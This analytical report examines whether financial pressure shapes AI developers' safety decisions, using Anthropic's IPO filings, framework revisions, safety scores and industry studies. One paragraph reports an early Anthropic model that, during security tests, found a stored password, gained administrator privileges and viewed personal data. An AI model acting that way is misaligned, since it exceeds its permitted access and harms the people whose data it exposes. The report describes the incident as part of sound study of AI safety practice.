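The most informative safety statement in the S-1 is that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to make the model's weights harder to steal. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and the weights are the numbers that store what it learned. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying Anthropic or keeping its safeguards.

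Anthropic did not identify the model, give the date or reveal whether the delay changed its launch schedule, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), so outsiders can only guess at the cost. If the delay pushed the launch back by the same amount of time, the cost would be roughly on the scale of the earlier estimate for a month's lost growth, about $1.8 billion in a single quarter. If the engineers used the month to finish work that would have held up the launch anyway, the delay may have cost almost nothing.

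The delay is evidence that Anthropic was not desperate for revenue or racing regardless of the consequences. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic put safety ahead of profit, because a stolen model is also a commercial disaster, and a company that cared only about money might spend a month protecting its most valuable asset.

Anthropic also disclosed that a configuration mistake had let four of its models get into outside computer systems during security tests. In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password, gained administrator privileges and looked at someone's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. These steps slowed development somewhat, but suspending a safety test also leaves the company knowing less about its model until the test resumes.

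On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model to improve safety*, reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic has not made clear whether this is the delay it described in October, an extension of it, or a new one, so an investigator who treats them as separate acts of restraint may be counting one delay twice.

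The announcement is still useful because a company that was careful only to protect a share sale should relax after the sale, and Anthropic publicly did the opposite. It also went further on its own than Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 would suggest, since it planned to try waiting 14 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wanted the industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

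Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning. Investors might have welcomed the caution, in which case stock market pressure would favour safety, at least for short delays. But Amodei announced new regulatory proposals in the same essay, and over the weekend insiders had passed around rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Any of these could have moved the price, so one morning's trading is poor evidence of what investors think about delays.

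### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, three months after telling the public that it had not. The two statements offer a rare chance to compare how a company describes the same risk in a securities filing and in a safety report.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company meets the threshold if it makes as much progress in one year as it would in two at the baseline pace. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic can meet the threshold before any of this happens, because the policy applies if the company will "observe or expect" the doubling.

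| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | Best estimate just below two, though "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" |
| Oct 26 | S-1 | It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| Nov 2 | First amendment | It might "imminently meet" the threshold |
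| Nov 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, but this was uncertain |
| Nov 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

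To see why METR's point matters, suppose the best estimate was 1.97, with a typical error of 0.3 in either direction (an error size invented for illustration). The true speed-up would then have had about a 46% chance of being above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance. "Less than two" correctly describes the estimate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Anthropic was safely below the line.

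Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not crossed the threshold in July. Its November statements are also consistent with each other, because the system card was about one model and the amendment was about where the company's research was heading. Evidence of acceleration also arrives late, since a model's test results come out months after the research that produced them.

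The case against Anthropic is mostly about what it withheld. Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report an admission that the speed-up could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR wrote in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including, as Zinner notes, forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could accelerate other developers. This is plausible, and sharing methods for speeding up AI research could be dangerous. But the redactions would also protect a commercial lead, so they don't show which reason mattered more.

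Some evidence suggests that legal liability made Anthropic more candid with investors than with the public. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only those pages would have missed it. Anthropic had also warned that it "may not identify" an acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened, which is the kind of change a securities lawyer would ask for.

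But other things changed too. The August report covered models from July, and by November Anthropic had several more months of results. Anthropic also made its determination five days after METR's public criticism, which could have prompted the determination even if securities law had no effect.

The admission also wasn't clearly against Anthropic's financial interests. Investors who are paying for rapid progress may be pleased to read that AI is doubling its pace. Under the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold requires more monitoring, security research and alignment testing, and a report on the results, but not a pause. Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to delay the determination if it had meant stopping work nine days before its shares began trading.

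For the same reason, financial pressure is a poor explanation for the cautious wording in August. A company trying to impress investors would be more likely to exaggerate how quickly its research was speeding up. The company might have understated the figure to avoid extra safety work or frightening headlines, but nothing in METR's published findings connects the wording to money.

Better evidence may come from the SEC's correspondence with Anthropic. The SEC normally publishes such letters at least 20 working days after a registration takes effect, which here means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. If SEC staff asked about the threshold, the letters would help show whether investor protection or new evidence produced the changes. Companies must also make their confidential drafts public before marketing their shares, so an investigator can compare the safety passages in Anthropic's June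 draft with those in the October version.

### Why safety spending is hard to find

The figures from Anthropic's filing that attracted attention were for revenue, losses, donations and computing. None was for safety spending, which US rules don't require companies to disclose. To check whether a partial figure appears somewhere in the filing, a reader could search all 240,000 words for dollar amounts near words such as "safety," "alignment" and "safeguards."

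Companies usually disclose a separate figure for a cost when they need it to explain their results. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to Rijo, the company attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Anthropic gave a figure for the donation charges because they helped turn a profit into a loss. Safety spending could be just as large and not be disclosed separately if it rose steadily along with other costs.

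A new accounting rule will reveal little about spending on AI safety. For financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, listed American companies must break down their main expenses by type, such as employee pay and depreciation. But pay for researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour will still be included in the same total as pay for engineers who train them.

A safety budget could also omit the largest cost, which is lost growth. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. If 150 people moved in total, at $2 million a year each, the company would be redirecting $300 million of labour, or less than half a percent of its annualised revenue. A month's lost growth could cost six times as much, but the accounts would not list it as a cost.

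### SpaceX, Microsoft and Alphabet

Other companies' filings contain more information about AI finances than about safety. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed to sell shares before Anthropic published its own S-1. Smalera notes that outsiders learned from SpaceX's filing about its contract to supply Anthropic with computing, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year.

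The contract is also evidence about SpaceX, which was renting chips to a rival. A company determined to win a race would normally keep its chips for its own models, so SpaceX may have preferred the cash or had more chips than xAI could use. The contract covers computing power and doesn't show how much testing xAI does. SpaceX can also support its AI business with money from rockets and satellite internet, so an investigator needs the results of the AI business alone to judge whether xAI is short of money.

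Microsoft's reports contain indirect evidence about OpenAI, because Microsoft owns a large stake and includes a share of OpenAI's results in its own. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, that share reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring that October and somewhat more before it, so OpenAI probably lost around $10 billion or more in three months. The next quarter, Microsoft reported a $7.6 billion gain from OpenAI, but this came mostly from the restructuring, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had become profitable.

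Alphabet spent about $91 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025. It reports the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities," together with various corporate expenses, so an outsider can't calculate what Gemini costs to build, let alone what Google spends on testing it.

### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI developers, also requires developers to publish information about safety. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.

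Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. These summaries cover the kind of risk behind Anthropic's threshold, but they are confidential.

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a developer to explain its motive for changing its framework. The developer must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification for any material change. This could reduce the silent revisions that Zhu counted, but a company can comply by giving a technical reason and omitting a commercial one. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation,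 while the investor with a million shares in the earlier example could claim $40 million. A company's lawyers therefore have more reason to check what it tells investors than what it says under SB 53.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, normally before release. They need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce serious risks, so European regulators see much more than the public does.

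The code requires managers to make sure that the people responsible for serious risks have enough staff, funding and computing power, and it suggests at least 20 working days for most model evaluations. If a developer that signed the code gave testers only a few days, the AI Office could ask why. But the code does not require any company to publish a safety budget or explain whether a funding deadline affected a test.

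There are sensible reasons to leave out motive and budget. Regulators can block a dangerous model without knowing the developer's motive. Motives are also hard to verify, and companies asked to state them would probably all write that they wanted to serve their users. Budgets are easier to check, but a developer can spend a lot on poor tests or very little on good ones.

### Which disclosures would help most

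The dates of safety tests and the funding terms that depend on a launch would be more useful for detecting financial pressure than a total for safety spending. Neither disclosure is enough alone, since tests can change for technical reasons and a company may collect a conditional payment without hurrying.

- **Test dates.** For each major model, a developer could publish when safety testing began, how long managers had planned for it, when it ended and who approved any change.
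- **Funding conditions.** A developer could disclose any payment that depends on a release date, a model's abilities or a sales target. The milestone in Amazon's agreement with OpenAI, which the companies redacted, is the sort of term that matters here.
- **Computing power for safety research.** The share should cover a stated period and use a fixed definition, to avoid another argument like the one over OpenAI's promised 20%.
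- **Safety staff.** The number should count full-time equivalents and list transfers separately. Anthropic's figure of more than 100 people would mean more if outsiders knew how many it started with.

Suppose a developer planned ten weeks of tests for each of six models. It finished the tests for four models but stopped after five weeks for the other two. If large payments depended on the launch of those two models but not the other four, financial pressure would deserve serious attention as an explanation, particularly if no rival was about to launch. That explanation would be much weaker if the shortened tests had no connection with the payments.

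A developer required to report cutting a safety test short might plan shorter tests from the start. To detect this, outsiders would need to compare planned test lengths over several years and ask an auditor to check them against internal records. Companies would also object to revealing funding terms to rivals. They could disclose whether any funding depended on a product launch, and roughly how much, without describing the product.

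Anthropic could make the disclosures outside an S-1. Chakravorti proposes that it publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering the harms its products cause other people and whether the staff who check AI systems have the time and authority to overrule them. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report periodically to shareholders on their public purpose, and Anthropic could add test dates and staff numbers to that report without a new law.

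## Cash-rich and cash-constrained developers compared

Outsiders can't see most developers' test dates or funding terms, but they can compare developers whose finances differ. If a shortage of money leads to unsafe choices, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which pay for AI out of large profits, should make safer choices than developers that depend on investors' money. If racing leads to unsafe choices, there is less reason to expect a difference, since rich companies race too.

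### Which developers are short of money

| Developer | Cash and short-term investments | Profit or loss | Computing commitments or investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $127bn, end of 2025 | $132bn profit in 2025 | Planned to invest $175–185bn in 2026 |
| Microsoft | $95bn, June 2025 | $102bn profit in the year to June 2025 | Invested $88bn that year |
| Meta | $82bn, end of 2025 | $60bn profit in 2025 | Planned to invest $115–135bn in 2026 |
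| Anthropic | $132bn, June 2026 | $0.6bn operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 | $901bn, running to 2045 |
| OpenAI | Not public | $13.5bn operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 | $750bn through 2030 |
| xAI | Not separate from SpaceX | Burned $7.8bn in the first nine months of 2025 | Not public |

The first three rows come from the companies' annual results, and the xAI figure comes from a Bloomberg report. The last column combines investment plans, which a company can cut, with signed contracts, which it can't easily escape.

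Reports of OpenAI's quarterly loss differ. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites the Financial Times for $13.5 billion, while *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal for $10.9 billion. According to *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026), the lower figure is an adjusted loss, so it probably leaves out costs such as stock-based pay. Anthropic made a profit in the same quarter by its own adjusted measure.

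In June 2026 Anthropic held slightly more cash than Alphabet had six months earlier. Alphabet was still in a much stronger position because it earns about that much every year, but "cash-constrained" describes Anthropic poorly in 2026. The term fits OpenAI better. The Information says OpenAI is on track to burn $40 billion in 2027, and Radar Digital reports that it has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, which would cover six months of that spending.

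The cash-rich companies also seek money from investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. In October, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in a share offering, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That is more than all the cash Meta held at the end of 2025. Neither company is likely to run out of money, but both may care more about investors' approval than they did two years ago.

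### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments run from about $266 billion to $901 billion, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6bn | S-1, October 26 | Fixed or minimum purchases agreed by June 30 |
| At least $518bn | Leaked draft, September | Expected spending with six partners over a decade |
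| About $800bn | Parekh's tally from the S-1 | Commitments to each named partner |
| $895.4bn | First amendment, November 2 | Purchases and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| $900.9bn | Second amendment, November 10 | Purchases and leases, updated |

Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains most of the gap. Besides the $265.6 billion of purchases, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and agreements made after June 30 added about $245 billion. The three total about $832 billion, close to Parekh's tally, but this is only a rough check because some of the measures in the filing overlap.

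*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives another total, $567 billion. It almost equals the leases plus the later agreements, so it may leave out the earlier purchases. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts only the minimum owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. That $276.2 billion is already part of the larger totals, so adding it to them would count it twice.

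The $901 billion is the best total for everything Anthropic has signed, but it overstates what the company is certain to pay. Of the $895.4 billion in the first amendment, $213.8 billion depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or came with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital. The total also leaves out $150–175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements with no fixed value.

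The timing of a developer's obligations affects financial pressure more than their total does. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its obligations to fall due before the end of 2030, while OpenAI has lower revenue and $750 billion in obligations over roughly the same period. OpenAI hasn't published a filing that explains its figure, so some of those obligations may also be conditional.

### Safety scores

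The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, asks outside experts to grade developers on safety. The experts use published information and companies' survey answers. The table shows grades from its December 2025 index beside ratings that SaferAI, a research organisation, gave companies' risk management in July 2025, as TIME reported them.

| Developer | Main source of money in 2025 | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
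|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | Investors | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Profitable parent | C | 20% |
| Meta | Own profits | D | 22% |
| xAI | Investors | D | 18% |

These scores don't support the idea that richer developers are safer. The two best performers depended on investors' money, and so did the worst performer in SaferAI's ratings.

SaferAI's researchers later examined twelve safety frameworks in more detail, scoring each against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Both companies depended on investors, so developers with the same kind of funding can write very different policies.

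One of the criteria Stelling and colleagues used to score companies' frameworks was a dedicated executive in charge of risk, who might resist commercial pressure from a manager in a hurry to launch. Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25%, while Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored 0%. Google and Meta could easily afford the salary, so a lack of money doesn't explain why their frameworks omit the role.

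All of these scores reward disclosure. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a company had written down a commitment, not whether or how well the company kept it. A company that tests carefully but discloses little could score worse than one that tests carelessly but discloses more.

### Who weakened their commitments

Changes to the frameworks seem to support the financial explanation better. Zhu traced individual commitments from one version of each framework to the next but did not group the developers by wealth. The published counts make that grouping possible. In the table below, "weakened" includes commitments that a developer removed or moved to another document. The table leaves out new commitments.

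| Developer | Weakened | Strengthened | Weakened, as a share of these changes | Weakened, as a share of all earlier commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 94% | 73% |
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 88% | 73% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 69% | 23% |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 65% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 58% | 32% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 46% | 22% |

For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta together, 43 of 77 changes were weakenings, or 56%. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI the figure was 176 of 215, or 82%. (Zhu's table also includes Naver, a South Korean internet company. Its rows add up to 307 changes where the text gives 306, but one change can't move either percentage by more than a point.)

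The gap remains if we classify xAI differently. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so xAI's June 2026 revision arguably belongs with the richer companies. Moving that revision changes the shares to 60% and 84%.

### Why the gap doesn't establish a financial cause

OpenAI and Anthropic weakened the largest share of their commitments, but they also have the highest safety scores. This makes sense if they started with more ambitious promises. Suppose two developers have identical policies today, and neither promises to pause training. If one of them used to make that promise, Zhu's method counts the change as a weakening. The other looks more reliable because it never made the promise.

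The wording of a promise has a similar effect. On Zhu's scale, "will" is stronger than "may", so a developer that wrote "we will" can't make the verb any stronger, while one that wrote "we may" has plenty of room to strengthen it.

The last column of the table is another reason for doubt. xAI weakened only 25% of its earlier commitments, about the same as Microsoft and Meta, even though it was burning close to $900 million a month in 2025. The 25% slightly understates how much xAI weakened its commitments, because one of its four revisions came after ten days and changed almost nothing. Without that revision, the share is 32%, the same as Google DeepMind's. By this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic account for the gap between cash-rich and cash-constrained developers.

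Changes also cluster within developers. Anthropic alone accounts for 117 of the 292, and one decision to restructure a framework can weaken dozens of commitments at once. Treating the changes as independent would therefore understate the probability of a gap as large as the one between 56% and 82% arising by chance, putting it at less than 1 in 10,000.

Treating each developer as one observation is safer. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six to call investor-funded. In four of them, the difference between the two groups' average shares is at least as large as the real one, in either direction, so the p-value is 0.2.

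Anthropic's finances also changed between its two big revisions. When it published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it was much smaller, with $386 million in revenue that year. When it published version 3.0, it had just raised $30 billion. The second revision accounts for more than half of Anthropic's weakenings, so counting all of them as the acts of a cash-constrained company is misleading.

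Rich developers also loosen their rules because of rivals. Unlike the previous version, Google DeepMind's third framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. OpenAI has a similar clause about rivals, though Google had far more money.

### What four developers can prove

With only four developers, even a perfect correlation between financial and safety rankings would be weak evidence. They can be ranked in 24 ways, all equally likely if finances had nothing to do with safety. One of these safety rankings would match the financial ranking exactly, and another would reverse it. A perfect correlation in either direction therefore has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, which misses the usual standard of 0.05.

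From highest to lowest, the four developers rank Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI by profit, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta by Future of Life Institute score. The rank correlation is −0.6, so the more profitable companies tended to score lower, but a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance 42% of the time.

With five developers in perfect order, the p-value would fall to 0.017. However, each added company also differs in ways other than wealth. Cohere is poorer than Google, but it also builds less capable models, so it has less reason to write detailed rules about catastrophic risks.

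### One developer before and after its finances change

A better design follows one developer as it becomes richer or poorer. This holds constant much of what differs between companies, such as their founders and culture. It works best with several observations on each side of the change and a second developer whose finances stayed about the same, because safety practices may be changing across the whole industry. The estimated effect is:

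(change at the developer whose finances changed) − (change at the comparison developer)

Anthropic had about $20 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and $132 billion six months later. It raised more in its public offering in November. The table shows some of its decisions from this period.

| Date | Finances | Safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $386m revenue that year | Version 2.0: weakenings were 82% of changes to existing commitments |
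| May 2025 | Had raised $3.5bn in March | Switched on costly protections against biological and chemical misuse |
| February 2026 | $30bn round on February 12 | Version 3.0: weakenings were 93%; refused the Pentagon's terms |
| April 2026 | $65bn round the following month | Version 3.1: five material changes among 61 commitments |
| November 2026 | Share sale of about $81bn | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

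As Anthropic's finances improved, the share of changes that weakened its written promises rose by about 11 points between its two large revisions. Google DeepMind's share fell from a little over 70% to 38% between its own two. Subtracting Google DeepMind's change from Anthropic's gives a relative increase of roughly 45 points, the opposite of what we would expect if financial pressure led companies to weaken their promises. But each company has only two revisions, on different dates, so the estimate is very uncertain.

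Anthropic's conduct fits the financial explanation somewhat better. A company with $132 billion can afford a six-week delay more easily than one with $20 billion. However, its models became more dangerous over the same period, which gave it more reason to delay whatever its finances. It had also paid for expensive safeguards in 2025, when it had much less money.

Global Data Center Hub reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, and its leases that had not yet started rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion. Its cash grew about as fast as those leases, so the company still needed rapid growth.

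**xAI.** SpaceX's takeover of xAI is easier to interpret in one respect, because Elon Musk ran both companies before and after. Across the three revisions before the takeover, 19 of 32 changes to existing commitments (59%) weakened them. In the only revision since, published in June 2026, 24 of 34 did (71%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but there's no sign that having a richer owner led xAI to strengthen its commitments. xAI also didn't start explaining its revisions.

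SpaceX sold shares to the public that same month, so xAI may have replaced one form of financial pressure with another. A fairer test would use later revisions and the time xAI takes to publish model cards, which was 42 days for Grok 4 in 2025.

OpenAI is the opposite case, since its finances worsened in the second half of 2026. If money drove its safety decisions, it should have become less careful, but it paused work on Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Most of the bad financial news came after those decisions, so its decisions in early 2027 will be a better test.

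The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The evidence so far is mainly a baseline from before the listings. The Future of Life Institute raised Z.ai's safety grade from F in July 2025 to D in December. DeepSeek, which relied on a hedge fund for money, also rose from F to D, so Z.ai's improvement doesn't look like an effect of preparing to sell shares.

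Zhu traced revisions by seven developers, none of them Chinese, so there is no comparable record of Chinese developers' written promises. The listings may also have been too small to relieve much financial pressure, since Z.ai sought only enough money to cover about a year of losses. But the listings require both companies to publish regular accounts, so an investigator can now see when either runs short of money and check whether it starts releasing models with less testing than DeepSeek does.

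## Evidence from other industries on money and safety

There are too few AI developers to show whether a shortage of money makes companies less careful. Economists have much more data on airlines and factories. American regulators have counted plane crashes and workplace injuries for decades, and listed companies publish their accounts, so researchers can check whether accidents become more common when money is short.

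### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) with its accidents the following year, because a crash costs money and a same-year comparison could have confused cause and effect. She also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over time.

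An increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin, a typical variation in Rose's data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that some airlines just have managers who are good at both making money and preventing crashes.

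The main weakness is that accidents are rare. Even with nearly 1,000 accidents in Rose's data, mostly without deaths, her main estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The link seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect at the largest. She suggested that federal inspectors may leave the largest airlines less room to cut safety, or that those airlines may find it easier to raise money.

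Lost luggage and late flights are much more common than crashes, so they are easier to study. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) cites research by Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios, who found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more bags and had fewer on-time arrivals. This is only indirect evidence about safety, because an airline with worse service could still maintain its planes properly.

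A later study complicates Rose's result. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. If that is right, airlines are most dangerous when they are close to their profit goals and a small saving could decide whether they meet them. An airline in deep financial trouble might be safer than one that is doing fairly well.

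### Separating a shortage of cash from other causes

Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. Future debt did not predict current injuries, so injuries probably did not cause the debt. But when they compared each workplace only with itself, they found no link between injuries and either the company's cash balance or its cash flow. They warned against treating the debt result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

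Cohn and Wardlaw's ideal experiment would give extra cash to one of two identical companies and see whether its injury rate fell. This experiment is close to the counterfactual test for AI developers. Nobody can run this experiment, so they looked for events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

| Event | Whose cash changed | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
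|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Companies with foreign profits gained | 8.7% fewer | Not statistically significant in one of two models when they matched workplaces within industries |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Companies with a lot of debt falling due lost | 11.9% more | Injuries in the two groups were already following different trends |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil companies gained when prices rose | 8.4% fewer at their non-oil workplaces | Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

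If an oil company also owns a plastics factory, a higher oil price gives the company more cash but shouldn't otherwise make the factory safer. Cohn and Wardlaw compared such factories with similar ones whose owners did not produce oil. They also compared workplaces in the same industry and year, so an industry-wide increase in competition could not explain the result.

The table shows the effects of gaining or losing cash equal to about 15% of a company's assets, far more than most of these companies gained or lost. The tax holiday gave the average affected company cash equal to about 4% of its assets, and injuries at its workplaces fell by roughly 2.4%.

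Together these comparisons are fairly good evidence, though none is convincing alone. The three events affected mostly different companies, so some other cause would have had to produce the same pattern each time.

Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation is that safety spending pays off slowly, through fewer stoppages and lawsuits, and that the benefit is hard to measure. A company short of cash may therefore turn down safety work that would eventually pay for itself.

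*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall products and had more frequent and severe recalls. The study also used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, and found more recalls at companies that had a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, though, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

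*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke a loan covenant, a condition such as a limit on debt. Breaking a covenant gives the lender more power over the company. Workplace safety got worse after companies broke one, and the proposed reason is that lenders push for lower costs. Investors who attach conditions to their money could put similar pressure on an AI developer.

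### Earnings targets

Investors can also pressure a company through its share price. Stock analysts forecast quarterly profit per share, and the share price may fall sharply if the company misses a forecast by even a cent. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied whether this pressure affects workers' safety, and summarised their results in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

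Caskey and Ozel used more than 35,000 annual injury reports from workplaces owned by 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. They suspected that companies that met earnings forecasts, or beat them by no more than two cents a share, had strained to do so. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a median injury rate of 4.24 per 100 employees at these companies, compared with 3.69 at others. After Caskey and Ozel accounted for other differences, the gap was between 5% and 15%. Their summary puts it at roughly 12%.

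They found that injuries at the suspect companies were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. This suggests two causes: managers saved money on safety, and employees worked faster or for longer.

The comparison counts a company that strained to reach the forecast and missed by a cent as one of the "other" companies. If many of those other companies were also under pressure, the true effect is larger than the estimate. But Caskey and Ozel had no event like the oil price swings that put pressure on some companies at random, so companies that just meet forecasts may differ from the rest in ways the study did not measure.

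The effect was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise an employer's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts. Governments often refuse to hire firms with poor safety records. Pressure from investors therefore seems to harm safety less when others make injuries expensive for the company.

### Studies with the opposite result

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell after private equity buyouts, even though these are financed largely with borrowed money, which might be expected to raise injuries. They compared each workplace whose listed parent company went through a buyout between 1997 and 2007 with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group, beginning in the second year and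 lasting at least until the fourth. Government inspectors also found fewer violations, so the companies probably weren't just reporting fewer injuries.

This is consistent with the earlier result on debt, because injuries fell less after buyouts that involved more borrowing. Other changes seem to have outweighed the effect of the debt. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored the business more closely. The improvement was also larger at companies that many analysts had followed, perhaps because a private company no longer has to meet quarterly forecasts, though Cohn and colleagues call this speculative. The main weakness of this evidence is that private equity firms choose which companies to buy, and may pick ones that were easy to improve.

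Companies whose injury rates fell more were also more likely to go public later. Owners who plan to sell shares might want a clean safety record, or better-run companies might be both safer and easier to sell.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak. Analysts may put pressure on companies with their forecasts, but they may also reduce carelessness by asking questions.

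Companies sometimes become less safe when they have more money. A team led by Kerwin Charles found that when the price of the mineral rose by 1%, serious injuries and deaths in American mines rose by 0.15%, according to Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says*. If the same relationship held for large changes, doubling the price would raise injuries and deaths by about 11%. This is not financial pressure under the counterfactual test, because a mine owner with another year of cash would still want to dig faster when each tonne was worth more. An AI developer whose product is selling very well is in a similar position, because every week of delay is expensive.

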